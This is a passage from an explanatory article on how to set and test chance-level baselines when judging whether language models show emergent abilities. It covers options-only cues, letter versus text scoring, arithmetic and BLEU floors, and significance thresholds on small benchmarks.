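A model at chance gets 0, and a perfect model gets 1. The formula follows from assuming that a model knows the answers to a share m of the questions and guesses on the rest with success rate c. Its accuracy is then a = m + (1 − m)c, and solving for m gives m = (a − c)/(1 − c).

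A model that scores 60% on two-option questions has a chance-corrected score of (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20. A model that scores 40% on four-option questions has (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. Both do as well as a test-taker who knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest. On MMLU, the same correction changes GPT-3's score from 43.9% to 25%, and the scores of the three smaller GPT-3 models to about 1%, 0% and 1%.

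Cohen's kappa, which Balepur and colleagues use, has the same form, with c as the agreement expected by chance given how often the model and the human annotators each use every label. For the judge that always answers "not flawed", chance agreement is 93%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. Gemma's kappa is 0.02 and GPT-5's is 0.30.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but test-takers often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question but cannot choose between the other two would score 50%, or 33% after correction, without being sure of a single answer. The formula also doesn't specify which chance level c to use. There is some reason to consider 39%, which would make GPT-3's corrected score on MMLU 8%.

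### Answering without the question

A question-blind baseline is the score reached without reading the question. Mantha measured a simple one for the medical exams by picking whichever option was most often a correct answer in the training questions. This works because exam answers, such as the names of drugs and organs, recur. The 134,416 training questions had only 65,649 distinct answers. The baseline scored 28.09%, three points above the chance level of 25.04%. One of Mantha's untrained systems, which chose the option whose internal representation was most similar to the question's, scored 27.04%, two points above chance but below the question-blind baseline.

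Chandak and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the correct answer from the options alone, leaving it to learn the cues during training. They then tested it on questions it had not seen. They trained on a benchmark's training questions where these existed, and otherwise on half of the test, scoring the other half. The table shows their results, with a final column that applies the chance correction using uniform guessing as the chance level.

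| Benchmark | Uniform guessing | Options only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (expert-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a text's continuation) | 25% | 87% | 83% |

The MMMU Pro result is the most striking because the model was given neither the question nor the image. A researcher who set chance at 10% would judge a model that scored 45% to be far above chance, even though a smaller model with no access to the image had scored higher.

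The cues come from the way people and models write wrong answers. On the original TruthfulQA, a test-taker could often succeed by choosing the odd one out. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of MMLU's four, with the extra wrong ones written by a language model. This reduced the uniform guessing score from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score is slightly higher than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suggest that wrong answers written by models make the problem worse. Filtering a benchmark can also fail to remove the cues. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such flaws. Models prompted with only the options score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but after finetuning the options-only score is 93%, higher than on HellaSwag.

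These results show that 1/k is often too low an estimate of the score a test-taker can get without seeing the question. They do not show that models get their ordinary scores this way. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model need not use such cues when it can see the question. Their results also suggest that finding the cues takes training, since Qwen3-4B without finetuning scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when they prompted it with the options. The few-shot prompts in the 2022 survey gave models a handful of examples at most, so the finetuned baseline is stricter than those experiments require. It is most appropriate for models trained on similar questions.

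Balepur and colleagues object to treating every correct answer found from the options alone as a shortcut. In their example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test-taker might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. But they might also notice that the other items are hard to dispose of, work out that the question is about recycling, and choose the can because it is recyclable. Reconstructing the question this way uses much of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

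To separate these cases, they asked three leading models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model judged whether the guess matched the original. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions that counted as having a shortcut fell from 83% to 6% after they removed those where the models had inferred the question. The judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, but the drop is far too large for its errors to explain. On MMLU, they found shortcuts in about 12% of questions. Ten commercial models averaged 76% on these questions and 80% on the others, which suggests that strong models do not rely on the shortcuts when they can see the question.

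Reconstructing the question from the options uses the ability being tested, so by definition it should not count toward the chance level. The options-only score of a very capable model is therefore a poor baseline for a knowledge test. This objection is weaker for the 39% on MMLU, which came from a model with 4 billion parameters trained to predict answers, although such a model might also infer some questions. Results from leading models are also weak evidence about the small models on a scaling curve, which may have only shortcuts to rely on.

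For a claim of emergence, the most informative design is to test every model on the curve twice with the same prompt format, once with the question and once without. Let s(x) be the ordinary score of a model of scale x and b(x) its score without the question. The chance criterion then asks for a scale x* such that

- s(x) ≈ b(x) for x below x*, and s(x) well above b(x) beyond it.

Unlike 1/k, b(x), the accuracy a model reaches without seeing the question, can rise with scale. For example, if a smaller model scores 25% with or without the question, and a larger one scores 40% with it and 38% without it, the larger model has mostly become better at choosing an answer from the options alone. Compared with a fixed chance level of 25%, the same scores would look like an emerging ability to answer the questions.

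Mantha used another control that paired each question with the options from a different question, and accuracy fell to chance. This is good evidence that the trained systems, the best of which scored 46.0%, were using the question, because a system that relied on the popularity of certain answers would still have scored above chance.

### Scoring letters and scoring texts

The method used to get an answer from a model can also affect whether a small model scores at chance. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compares the two usual methods. One of its example questions asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the choices.

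In letter scoring, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one of the labels A to D. In text scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator adds each option in turn ("Answer: basalt", then "Answer: iron" and so on) and takes the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Brown and colleagues used this method with GPT-3 because it produced much better results.

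Text scoring needs an adjustment for the length and familiarity of the options, because a longer answer usually has a lower probability. If P(a | q) is the probability of answer a after question q, evaluators can compare

- ln P(a | q), with no adjustment;
- ln P(a | q) divided by the number of tokens or characters in a; or
- ln [P(a | q) / P(a | u)], where u is the bare prompt "Answer:".

The last version removes the advantage of phrases that the model finds likely regardless of the question. Small details of the adjustment can affect scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by the number of characters slightly improves some models' scores. Gu and colleagues attribute this to "yes" happening to have one more letter than "no".

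The 15 models tested had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters and above chance with texts. The strongest models scored higher with letters. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with texts. Other tasks showed a similar pattern. The table gives MMLU scores for some of the smaller models. Each score uses five worked examples and whichever method gave the higher result.

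| Model | Parameters | Best MMLU score | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 31.1% | Texts |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 33.4% | Texts |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 1.6 billion | 40.4% | Letters |
| Pythia-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 37.7% | Texts |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 40.5% | Texts |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 7 billion | 54.4% | Letters |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 66.6% | Letters |

A model's size does not determine which method suits it. StableLM2 does better with letters at 1.6 billion parameters, while OLMo-7B still does better with texts. OLMo's developers announced a 24-point improvement on MMLU for the newer version of the 7-billion-parameter model, but the table shows a gain of 14 points. The other 10 points probably reflect the older version's difficulty with letters. The table doesn't show this difficulty because it gives only each model's better score from the two methods.

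Wiegreffe and colleagues explain that answering with a letter is harder than answering in words because a model must also connect the right answer with its label, a skill that *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* calls symbol binding. To test this skill alone, they wrote questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. Every model they tested gave the right colour every time when it could answer in words. Some did badly when they had to give the letter, so the format must have caused the failure.

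They also tested copies of OLMo 7B saved at different points in its training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to nearly 100%, while some of the same copies still did poorly on harder tests. Gu and colleagues saw the consequence on MMLU with a slightly earlier version of the model, whose letter score stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens of training while its text score was already informative. The letter score then rose above the text score, which levelled off.

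An evaluator with only the letter scores would see a flat stretch at 25% followed by a clear rise, which is the pattern the chance criterion requires. The text scores show that the model was learning about the subjects during part of that flat stretch. These results come from one model during training, and the curve might look different across separately trained models of different sizes. However, the weak models in the table suggest that the same thing happens across sizes.

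Text scoring still needs a baseline. Mosolova and Seddah scored option texts on TriviaRoomQA and compared the results with 25%, but a model that scores texts does not guess uniformly. It may assign higher probability to correct answers because they are more natural phrases, whatever the question. As a simple control, the evaluator can replace the question with the bare prompt "Answer:" and record how often the most probable option is correct. This question-blind baseline uses the same P(a | u) as the adjustment above.

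OLMES requires evaluators to try both methods and report the better score for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later generation of OLMo models, follows this rule except on MMLU, where it uses only letters because all the models it compares do much better that way. The rule makes it less likely that a small model will score poorly only because it cannot handle letters. It also slightly favours models that guess, since the better of two chance-level scores tends to be a little above chance. For a study of emergence, plotting both curves is more useful than plotting the maximum, because the gap between them shows where the format causes a flat stretch.

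### The line on MMLU

Wei and colleagues used 25% as the random level on MMLU, which is correct for uniform guessing among four options. Cavalin and colleagues mention some questions with three options, but a few of those would barely change the average chance level.

Raising the baseline from 25% to the options-only score of 39% does not change the conclusion that the small models do no better than guessing, because a model at 25% beats neither baseline. It does weaken the claim that the largest GPT-3 does better than guessing, because its 43.9% is 19 points above uniform guessing but only 5 points above the options-only score. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scores slightly below 39%. Gopher's 60.0% and Chinchilla's 67.6% are more than 20 points above 39%, so both models do better than guessing under either baseline.

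The 39% baseline is probably too strict for GPT-3, because it comes from a model trained on MMLU's answer options, whereas GPT-3 saw at most five worked examples. The fair comparison would be GPT-3's own score with the questions removed. Wei and colleagues report that Gopher and Chinchilla improved most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. We would expect this pattern if wording cues contributed, since phrases offer more cues than numbers, but also if the science questions were harder.

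Scoring MMLU by the text of the answers instead of their letters could undermine the claim that small models lack the ability it tests. Gu and colleagues note that evaluators almost always score MMLU by letters, which often gives near-random results for weaker models. Pythia-6.7B reached 37.7% when scored by answer text, while the GPT-3 model of about the same size reached 24.9% when scored by letters. The two models had different training data, so the scoring method cannot explain the whole gap, and some of Pythia's score may come from the wording of the options. Even so, the smaller GPT-3 models had probably learned something about at least some of MMLU's 57 subjects.

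The small models' scores show only that they could not pick the right letter more often than a guesser. Wei and colleagues suggested that solving knowledge questions on many topics might require scaling past the threshold of 70 to 280 billion parameters. The scores cannot support that conclusion without evidence that the small models could use the multiple-choice format. The colour questions would test this. If the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 failed them, we could infer almost nothing about what it knew from its 26.0% on MMLU. If it passed, the small models' flat scores would be much better evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

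## Setting the chance level for generated answers

When a model writes its own answer, the evaluator has no list of options to count. If k is the number of texts the model could write, 1/k is practically zero. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 and LaMDA score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Wei and colleagues set the chance level for arithmetic at zero and treat these scores as random performance, but they do not describe a way of guessing that would produce them.

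### When zero is a fair floor

Under exact match, a model that ignores the question has an expected score of q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …, as in the multiple-choice case, but the sum now covers every answer the model might write. Here qᵢ is how often the model gives answer i, and rᵢ is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. The expected score can't exceed the largest rᵢ, which the model would get by always giving the most common correct answer. If that share is tiny, zero is a fair chance level. Evaluators can check this by counting how often each answer appears in the answer key.

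The commonest answer is only one of the baselines an evaluator could use:

- An even guess over the possible answers is the nearest equivalent of 1/k. It is easy to calculate if the set of possible answers is finite, but real models don't spread their guesses evenly.
- The commonest answer is the counterpart of the majority baseline for multiple-choice tests. It resembles a model that always writes its most probable text and falls back on one favourite answer when it cannot do the task. However, the model's favourite may not be the commonest answer in the key.
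- Copying the input takes no understanding, and a language model can easily fall into it, because its training rewards it for continuing a text in the same vein. Copying matters most when the correct answer resembles the question.
- A random choice among words of the right kind suits few-shot prompting, where the worked examples show the model what sort of answer to give.

### Three-digit addition

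Suppose a test picks two whole numbers at random from 0 to 999 and asks for their sum. The sum can be any whole number from 0 to 1,998, so there are 1,999 possible answers. A guess picked uniformly at random from these answers is right 1/1,999 of the time, or about 0.05%.

The sums are not equally common. Only one pair adds up to 0, while 1,000 pairs add up to 999 (0 + 999, 1 + 998 and so on). The probability of a sum s is

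- (s + 1)/1,000,000 for s from 0 to 999;
- (1,999 − s)/1,000,000 for s from 1,000 to 1,998.

The largest of these probabilities is 1,000/1,000,000, so always answering 999 scores 0.1%. Copying the first number is right whenever the second number is 0, so it also scores 0.1%. All three strategies score so close to zero that choosing between them makes no practical difference on a test of ordinary length.

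A guesser who can do part of a three-digit addition scores much higher than one who can do none of it. If the guesser adds only the hundreds digits, they still have to guess the sum of the numbers formed by the last two digits. The most likely sum is 99, which comes up 1% of the time, so always guessing it scores 1%. A guesser who gets every digit of the answer right except the last, and picks that one at random, scores 10%.

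The guesser can do even better. To get the tens digit right, the guesser must know whether the last digits of the two numbers add up to 10 or more. If they do, the most likely last digit of the answer is 0, and if they do not, it is 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 9 pairs add up to 10 and 10 pairs add up to 9, so a guesser who uses this information is right 19% of the time.

| What the guesser can do | Strategy | Score |
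|---|---|---|
| Name a possible sum | Even guess from 0 to 1,998 | 0.05% |
| Name the commonest sum | Always answer 999 | 0.1% |
| Repeat the question | Copy the first number | 0.1% |
| Add the hundreds digits | Assume that the rest adds up to 99 | 1% |
| Get every digit but the last | Pick the last digit at random | 10% |
| Get every digit but the last | Pick the likelier last digit given the carry | 19% |

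The chance level therefore depends on what we assume the guesser knows. Chance refers to a way of answering that does not use the ability being tested. Adding the hundreds digits is part of addition, so a model that scores 10% by getting most digits right has some of the ability and is not at chance. If the test is whether a model can do any part of three-digit addition, the chance level is about 0.1%. To claim that a model can add three-digit numbers reliably, an evaluator also needs to rule out partial strategies, and 19% is a more relevant figure for that.

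The chance level also depends on the range of numbers in the test. In addition problems where both numbers run from 100 to 999, copying one of them is never right, and always answering 1,099, the most common sum, is right 0.11% of the time. The range matters more for multiplication. If both factors run from 0 to 99, at least one is 0 in 199 of the 10,000 pairs, so always answering 0 scores almost 2%, but it scores 0% if the factors start at 10.

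A 2-point difference matters when researchers make claims about very low scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, generated extra test questions and found that even the smaller GPT-3 models scored above chance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Almost any reliable success on the addition task is above chance, but a model that scored 1% on multiplication could either have some skill or be answering 0 too often on a test that includes zeros.

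### Words of the right kind

A guesser who knows what an answer should look like has far fewer possibilities to choose from. In the word-unscrambling task in the 2022 survey, the model sees a word's letters in the wrong order and has to write the word. A random English word would almost never be right. But if the word has no repeated letters, putting the given letters in a random order would be right about 0.02% of the time for a seven-letter word (5,040 orders), 0.8% for a five-letter word (120 orders) and 17% for a three-letter word (6 orders). Zero is therefore a good estimate of the chance level for this task only if most of the words are long.

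In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, one of the studies behind the survey's eight examples of few-shot emergence, Patel and Pavlick (2022) calculated two random baselines for generated answers. They tested whether models trained only on text could connect words such as "left" or "north" to positions in a simple world, a grid of zeros containing a single 1, written out as text. Each prompt showed 20 solved grids, then a new one for which the model had to name the position of the 1. The tasks used six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top, bottom) and eight compass directions. In another task, the model had to name colours from their red, green and blue values, with 367 colour names in the set.

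The R-IV baseline ("random in-vocabulary") picks a random word from the model's whole vocabulary and scores 0.00 everywhere. The R-ID baseline ("random in-domain") picks only from the words in the relevant category and scores 0.16 for spatial terms, 0.13 for compass directions and 0.00 for colours. These scores are 1/6, 1/8 and 1/367 to two decimal places (with 1/6 rounded down), so chance for R-ID is 1/k, where k is the number of words in the category. Patel and Pavlick point out that the models, like R-IV, can produce any word.

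They also ran a control with the labels assigned to positions at random, so that knowing what "left" means could not help. The table shows the results on new grids.

| Model or baseline | Spatial terms | Compass directions |
|---|---|---|
| Any word in the vocabulary (R-IV) | 0% | 0% |
| Any word in the category (R-ID) | 16% | 13% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 11% | 13% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 12% | 11% |
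| GPT-2, 774 million | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, random labels | 16% | 18% |

Whether the ability counts as emergent depends on the baseline. With the vocabulary baseline, chance is 0%, so all five models are above it and the ability is present even at 124 million parameters. With the in-domain baseline, chance is 16% or 13%, so the four GPT-2 models are at or below it and only GPT-3 is above, which is the pattern the chance criterion requires. Wei and colleagues write that performance on this task rises above random only with the largest GPT-3 model. This is true only with the in-domain baseline.

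The in-domain baseline is the better choice for this claim because the ability being tested is connecting words to positions. A model can learn from 20 worked examples that the answer should be a direction without making that connection. GPT-3's results with random labels support this choice, since it scored 16% and 18%, close to the in-domain baseline and far from zero.

The small models fell below the in-domain baseline partly because they often failed to name a direction or colour at all. If d is the share of answers that belong to the right category, and h is the share of those answers that are correct, the score is

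- a = d × h.

Patel and Pavlick report that d was 53% for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. A model that wrote a spatial term 53% of the time and chose it at random would score about 9%, and the smallest model scored 11%. (The 53% seems to cover all the categories together, so this comparison is rough.) Part of the rise from 11% to 45% comes from staying on topic more often. Most of it comes from choosing the right term, because the smallest model would have scored only about 21% if it had always stayed on topic with the same h. When prompted with a bare grid and no examples, the models tended to write more grids, a form of copying.

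### How lenient scoring raises the floor

A random baseline is valid only for the scoring rule it was designed for. Patel and Pavlick's main rule also accepts part of the correct answer, so "red" counts as correct for "deep tuscan red". A model that often outputs "red" will be marked correct on many shades, so the in-domain baseline of 1/367 is too low. When GPT-3 named colours from a part of the colour range that the prompt did not cover, it scored 23% with the true labels and 11% with random labels. The random-label score is a more realistic baseline than zero. Lenient scoring cannot fully explain it, because under exact match GPT-3 still scored 8% with random labels, against 19% with the true ones.

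The scoring rule also affects the study's most striking claim, that GPT-3 can name directions it has not seen in the prompt. For example, the prompt might show only north, east and northeast, while the test asks about south, west and southwest. Under the lenient rule, GPT-3 scored 28% on spatial terms and 30% on compass directions, well above the in-domain baseline. Under exact match, it scored between 9% and 14%, depending on the category and on how Patel and Pavlick chose the directions to hold back. That is no better than a random choice among six or eight words.

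Even the in-domain baseline is debatable in this test. A guesser who only repeats words from the prompt scores zero, because the prompt never contains the answer. A guesser who works out that the answer is one of the five compass directions not yet shown would score 20%, if all five were equally likely. The 1/8 baseline falls between these scores. We think the exact-match results are too close to these three values to show much, but the lenient results are above all of them.

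Allowing several attempts raises the chance level. Patel and Pavlick also count a model as correct if any of its three most probable answers is right, but they leave the baselines at 16% and 13%. Three different random guesses would include the right word 50% of the time when there are six words to choose from, and 37.5% of the time when there are eight. Under this rule, GPT-3 scored 64% for spatial terms and 60% for compass directions on the unseen directions. Its score for spatial terms is 48 points above the published baseline but only 14 points above three different guesses. This comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-3, because a model's three answers need not all be different or all be directions.

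### Scores that give partial credit

For longer answers, evaluators often use a score that rewards resemblance to the correct text. BLEU, a measure that researchers developed for machine translation, is a number between 0 and 1. In Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, 0 means that the output has no overlap with the reference translation and 1 means that the overlap is perfect. In its usual form, it is

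- BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and b is a penalty for answers that are too short.

A copied answer can score well on BLEU. Suppose the task is to correct the one wrong word in a ten-word sentence, and the model repeats the sentence unchanged. If the wrong word is the fifth, the copy matches 9 of 10 single words, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 sequences of four. Its BLEU score is (0.9 × 0.78 × 0.63 × 0.43)^(1/4), or about 0.66, while its exact-match score is 0. If the evaluator took zero as the chance level for BLEU, a model that had learned nothing about correcting sentences would appear to score far above chance.

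Wei and colleagues use BLEU to score a task in which the model converts text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a system of symbols for speech sounds. The smaller LaMDA models had an error rate (1 minus BLEU) of nearly 100%, so their output had almost no overlap with the target. Copying the input would probably score low too, because few whole words look the same in phonetic symbols and ordinary spelling. A measure that compared individual letters would give a copied input a higher score. For example, "best" is "bɛst" in phonetic symbols, so three of its four characters match. Zero is therefore a reasonable floor under BLEU but would not be under a letter-by-letter score. Wei and colleagues do not report the score of a copied input, which would be needed to confirm this.

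Wei and colleagues gave no partial credit on two other tasks, word unscrambling and one that involves repeating given words according to instructions. These tasks measure the ability to manipulate words in the input, and Wei and colleagues argue that measures such as BLEU, which give credit word by word, are not valid for that. A model that returned the right words in the wrong arrangement would get credit for words that were already in the prompt.

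BLEURT, a neural network based on BERT, is harder to interpret. It learned to predict how people would rate a text against a reference, first from many artificially altered sentences and then from human ratings. In some versions, these ratings are standardised for each rater, so 0 stands for an average rating and anything worse is negative. The developers advise users of these versions to compare scores with one another rather than interpret the absolute values. A later version produces scores roughly between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for random output, though scores can fall slightly outside that range.

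In their list of BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues set aside "few-shot nlg", saying they were "not sure why BLEURT is negative here". Standardised ratings are a likely explanation, if the benchmark used one of BLEURT's older versions. In *wrong output?*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ceyda reported a score of −1.37 for "this is a boat" against the reference "this is a test", and 1.01 for two identical sentences. This is one user's report about one version, but it fits the developers' description. On such a scale, a model that moves from −0.9 to −0.2 may have improved a great deal without reaching zero.

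The survey also plots three generated-answer tasks under every measure that BIG-Bench provides for them, including BLEU and BLEURT, and finds the same flat stretch followed by a rise under each one. This is good evidence that exact match alone did not create the pattern in those tasks. It does not show that the flat stretch is at chance, because each measure has its own chance level.

An evaluator can set a sensible chance level, c, by scoring several deliberately useless sets of answers and taking the highest score. These sets can be the input copied unchanged, the most common target repeated for every question, and the targets shuffled so that each question gets another question's answer. The chance correction for multiple-choice tests, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the model's score, still works if a perfect answer scores about 1, even when c is negative. With c = −0.9, a model that scores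 −0.2 has a corrected score of 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37.

### Answers that are hard to guess

Test designers can avoid much of this work by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess. The simplest method is to require an integer from a wide range. For AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, the prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) specifies an integer answer from 0 to 999. A uniform random guess is right 0.1% of the time, for an expected 0.03 correct answers on 30 problems. For other competitions, *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the model no range. It also has a language model check answers and instructs it to accept only trivial formatting differences, which keeps the scoring close to exact match and the chance level close to zero.

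A benchmark with integer answers can still have a high chance level. *RIMO* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, includes 335 problems rewritten so that each has a single integer answer. One problem originally asked for a proof that several circles meet at a point, and the rewritten version asks how many points the circles have in common. Anyone who has seen a few such problems would guess 1. Another problem asks for the sum of a + b + c over every solution to an equation, and its answer is much harder to guess. To estimate the chance level for a benchmark like this, the evaluator should count how often each integer appears in the answer key, and check separately whether the wording of a question makes its answer easy to guess.

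FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI, sets an explicit limit on guessing. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) call its problems "guessproof" in *FrontierMath*. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, such as matrices, with "less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without the mathematical work". Reviewers check each problem for shortcuts. According to a contributor's account in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits.

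The 1% limit has to cover informed guesses as well as random ones, so it is much higher than the 1 in 10²⁰ chance of guessing a 20-digit number at random. A mathematician may suspect that the answer is a power of 2, or may solve a few small cases by computer and extrapolate the pattern. The models in Epoch AI's tests could write and run Python code, so they could make this kind of guess too. The 1% is the reviewers' judgement of what such a guesser could achieve, and nobody can calculate it from the number of digits.

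The 1% limit on guessing affects how to read the first results. In November 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems. On 300 problems, 2% is 6 correct answers, while guessing at the limit would yield 3. If the true rate was far below 1%, as the length of the answers suggests, a few correct answers would show real ability. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that models reached 10% to 25% within months of the benchmark's launch, which is more than guessing within the limit could explain.

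Some researchers doubt that hard-to-guess answers are enough. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) mentions *FrontierMath*'s limit among other safeguards, but argues that a correct final value may still come from memorisation, pattern-matching or a heuristic shortcut. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar point about olympiad problems, where guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. For example, a problem may ask for the smallest value of an expression in three variables that play identical roles. Setting the variables equal often gives the right number, but the hard part is proving that no smaller value exists.

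Whether such a guess counts as chance again depends on the ability under test. Spotting the symmetry is part of the skill of finding correct answers, but a correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model can prove theorems, so the evaluator needs to see the argument. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* therefore adds a set of 60 problems on which models get credit only for correct and relevant steps. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, also tells its contributors to avoid problems that a lucky guess could solve.

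Grading proofs takes a lot of work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that FirstProof, where people check the proofs, releases problems in batches of 10, whereas FrontierMath has hundreds because a program can grade an answer by comparing two numbers. Evaluators who want a scaling curve with many models and many questions will usually have to grade only final answers. They can make those answers as hard to guess as possible, though all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump.

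## Deciding whether a score is near chance or well above it

Wei and colleagues give no numerical cutoffs for "near-random" or "substantially above random", so an evaluator has to judge whether a score is far enough above chance. The cases they accepted and rejected give some idea of how far above chance a score had to be.

### What the 2022 verdicts imply

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" discounts GPT-3's score of about 55% on the two-way Word in Context task, its clearest rejection of a score slightly above chance. The gain seemed unrelated to scale and did not hold on the test set.

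Someone guessing on all 638 pairs in the development set would score 55% or more only about once in 160 attempts, so a score five points above chance, taken alone, looks like evidence of a weak ability. But Brown and colleagues tested eight model sizes, each with one worked example and with several, which makes 16 scores. If all 16 had come from guessing, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one reached 55%. They also tried several phrasings of the question, which gave more opportunities for a lucky score. Such a score would probably not recur on a fresh sample of questions, such as the test set.

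Wei and colleagues counted Gopher's jump to more than 20 points above random on TruthfulQA as emergent. Guessing would almost never produce a gap that large on a test of 100 or more questions. A guesser's score on such a test has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so 20 points is at least four standard deviations.

The arithmetic results fall in between. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where the model solved 8.4% of the additions, and four- and five-digit arithmetic as emerging at 175 billion, where it solved 9.3% of the five-digit additions. Correcting for chance leaves the 8.4% almost unchanged, because chance is close to zero, but reduces the 55% on Word in Context, a two-way task, to 10%. By this measure, the rejected gain was slightly larger than the accepted ones, so a rule based only on the size of the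 gain could not reproduce these decisions.

Brown and colleagues made a similar judgement by eye on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They write that only the largest GPT-3 "performs convincingly better than random (56%)" in any setting. They do not explain the 56%, but it may be the top of the usual range for guessing, since it is two standard deviations above 50% on a test of about 280 questions, the size of the development set. However, the 13-billion-parameter model also scored above 56%, with 60.6% using few-shot prompts and 62.8% using only an instruction. The largest model scored almost the same with only an instruction, at 63.5%.

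### How far luck can carry a guesser

A guesser who is right with probability c on each of N questions will not score exactly c. Each answer counts as 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise, so its variance is c(1 − c). If the guesses are independent, the variance of the average is c(1 − c)/N, and the standard deviation of the score is

- √(c(1 − c)/N).

For a set of 1,500 questions with three possible answers each, Brown and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.2%, which is what the formula gives for c = 1/3. The largest GPT-3 scored about 40% on this set, more than five standard deviations above chance, while the smaller models stayed around 33%.

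The table applies the formula to four-option questions, where c = 0.25. The third column gives the lowest score that fewer than 5% of guessers would reach, a common threshold for calling a model better than chance. The last column gives the true accuracy a model would need to reach that threshold four times out of five.

| Questions | Standard deviation | Line for "better than chance" | True accuracy that usually passes |
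|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.7 points | 40.6% | 47% |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 33.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27.4% | 29% |
| 14,079 (MMLU) | 0.4 points | 25.6% | 26% |

The row for 32 questions applies to "logical arguments", a BIG-Bench task that Wei and colleagues count as emergent for LaMDA, though they note that its small size may add noise. The number of answer options makes little difference, since the standard deviation on 32 questions would be 7.1 points with five options and 8.8 points with two. With four options, a model that could answer 35% of such questions would fail to reach the line about two times out of three, and its score would then look like guessing on the scaling curve.

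The formula covers only the luck of independent guesses, not a model's fixed habits, such as a preference for one letter, or an unlucky choice of worked examples that affects every answer at once. MMLU's social-science subjects contain more than 1,000 questions, so a guesser's standard deviation there is below 1.4 points. The smallest GPT-3 tested scored 30.9% on them, more than four standard deviations above the 25% expected from guessing, and the next larger one scored 21.6%, more than two below, so luck alone is a poor explanation for either score.

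### When no answer is right

If a model gets nothing right on a task where the chance level is close to zero, the formula gives no useful range. The evaluator can still work out how high the model's true success rate might be. A model with success rate p gets all N questions wrong with probability

- (1 − p)^N.

A model with a true success rate of 3/N has about a 5% chance of getting all N questions wrong. A model with a higher rate would probably have got at least one right, so 3/N is a reasonable upper bound on the true rate of a model that scores zero. The bound is 3% after 100 wrong answers, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.15% after 2,000. For 32 questions, the exact bound is about 9%.

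In one test, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 models 10,000 common words spelled backwards and asked for the original words. With few-shot prompts, the smallest model got none right, so its true accuracy was probably below 0.03%, while the largest got 44 right, or 0.44%. Brown and colleagues conclude that none of the models can do this task. That fairly describes what a user would see, but a model answering with random words would be unlikely to get 44 right. A model that copied its input would be right on words that read the same in both directions, such as "level", but the list probably contains far fewer than 44 of them.

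### "Near chance" needs its own test

The chance criterion requires a scaling curve on which large models score above chance and small models score near it. The usual significance test can support the first condition but not the second. If a small model's score falls below the line in the table, guessing could have produced it, but so could a weak ability.

On a test of only 32 questions, almost every weak model fails to score significantly above chance, so a curve of score against scale will tend to start flat whatever the models can do. An evaluator who treats "not significantly above chance" as "at chance" will therefore find more emergent abilities when tests are shorter.

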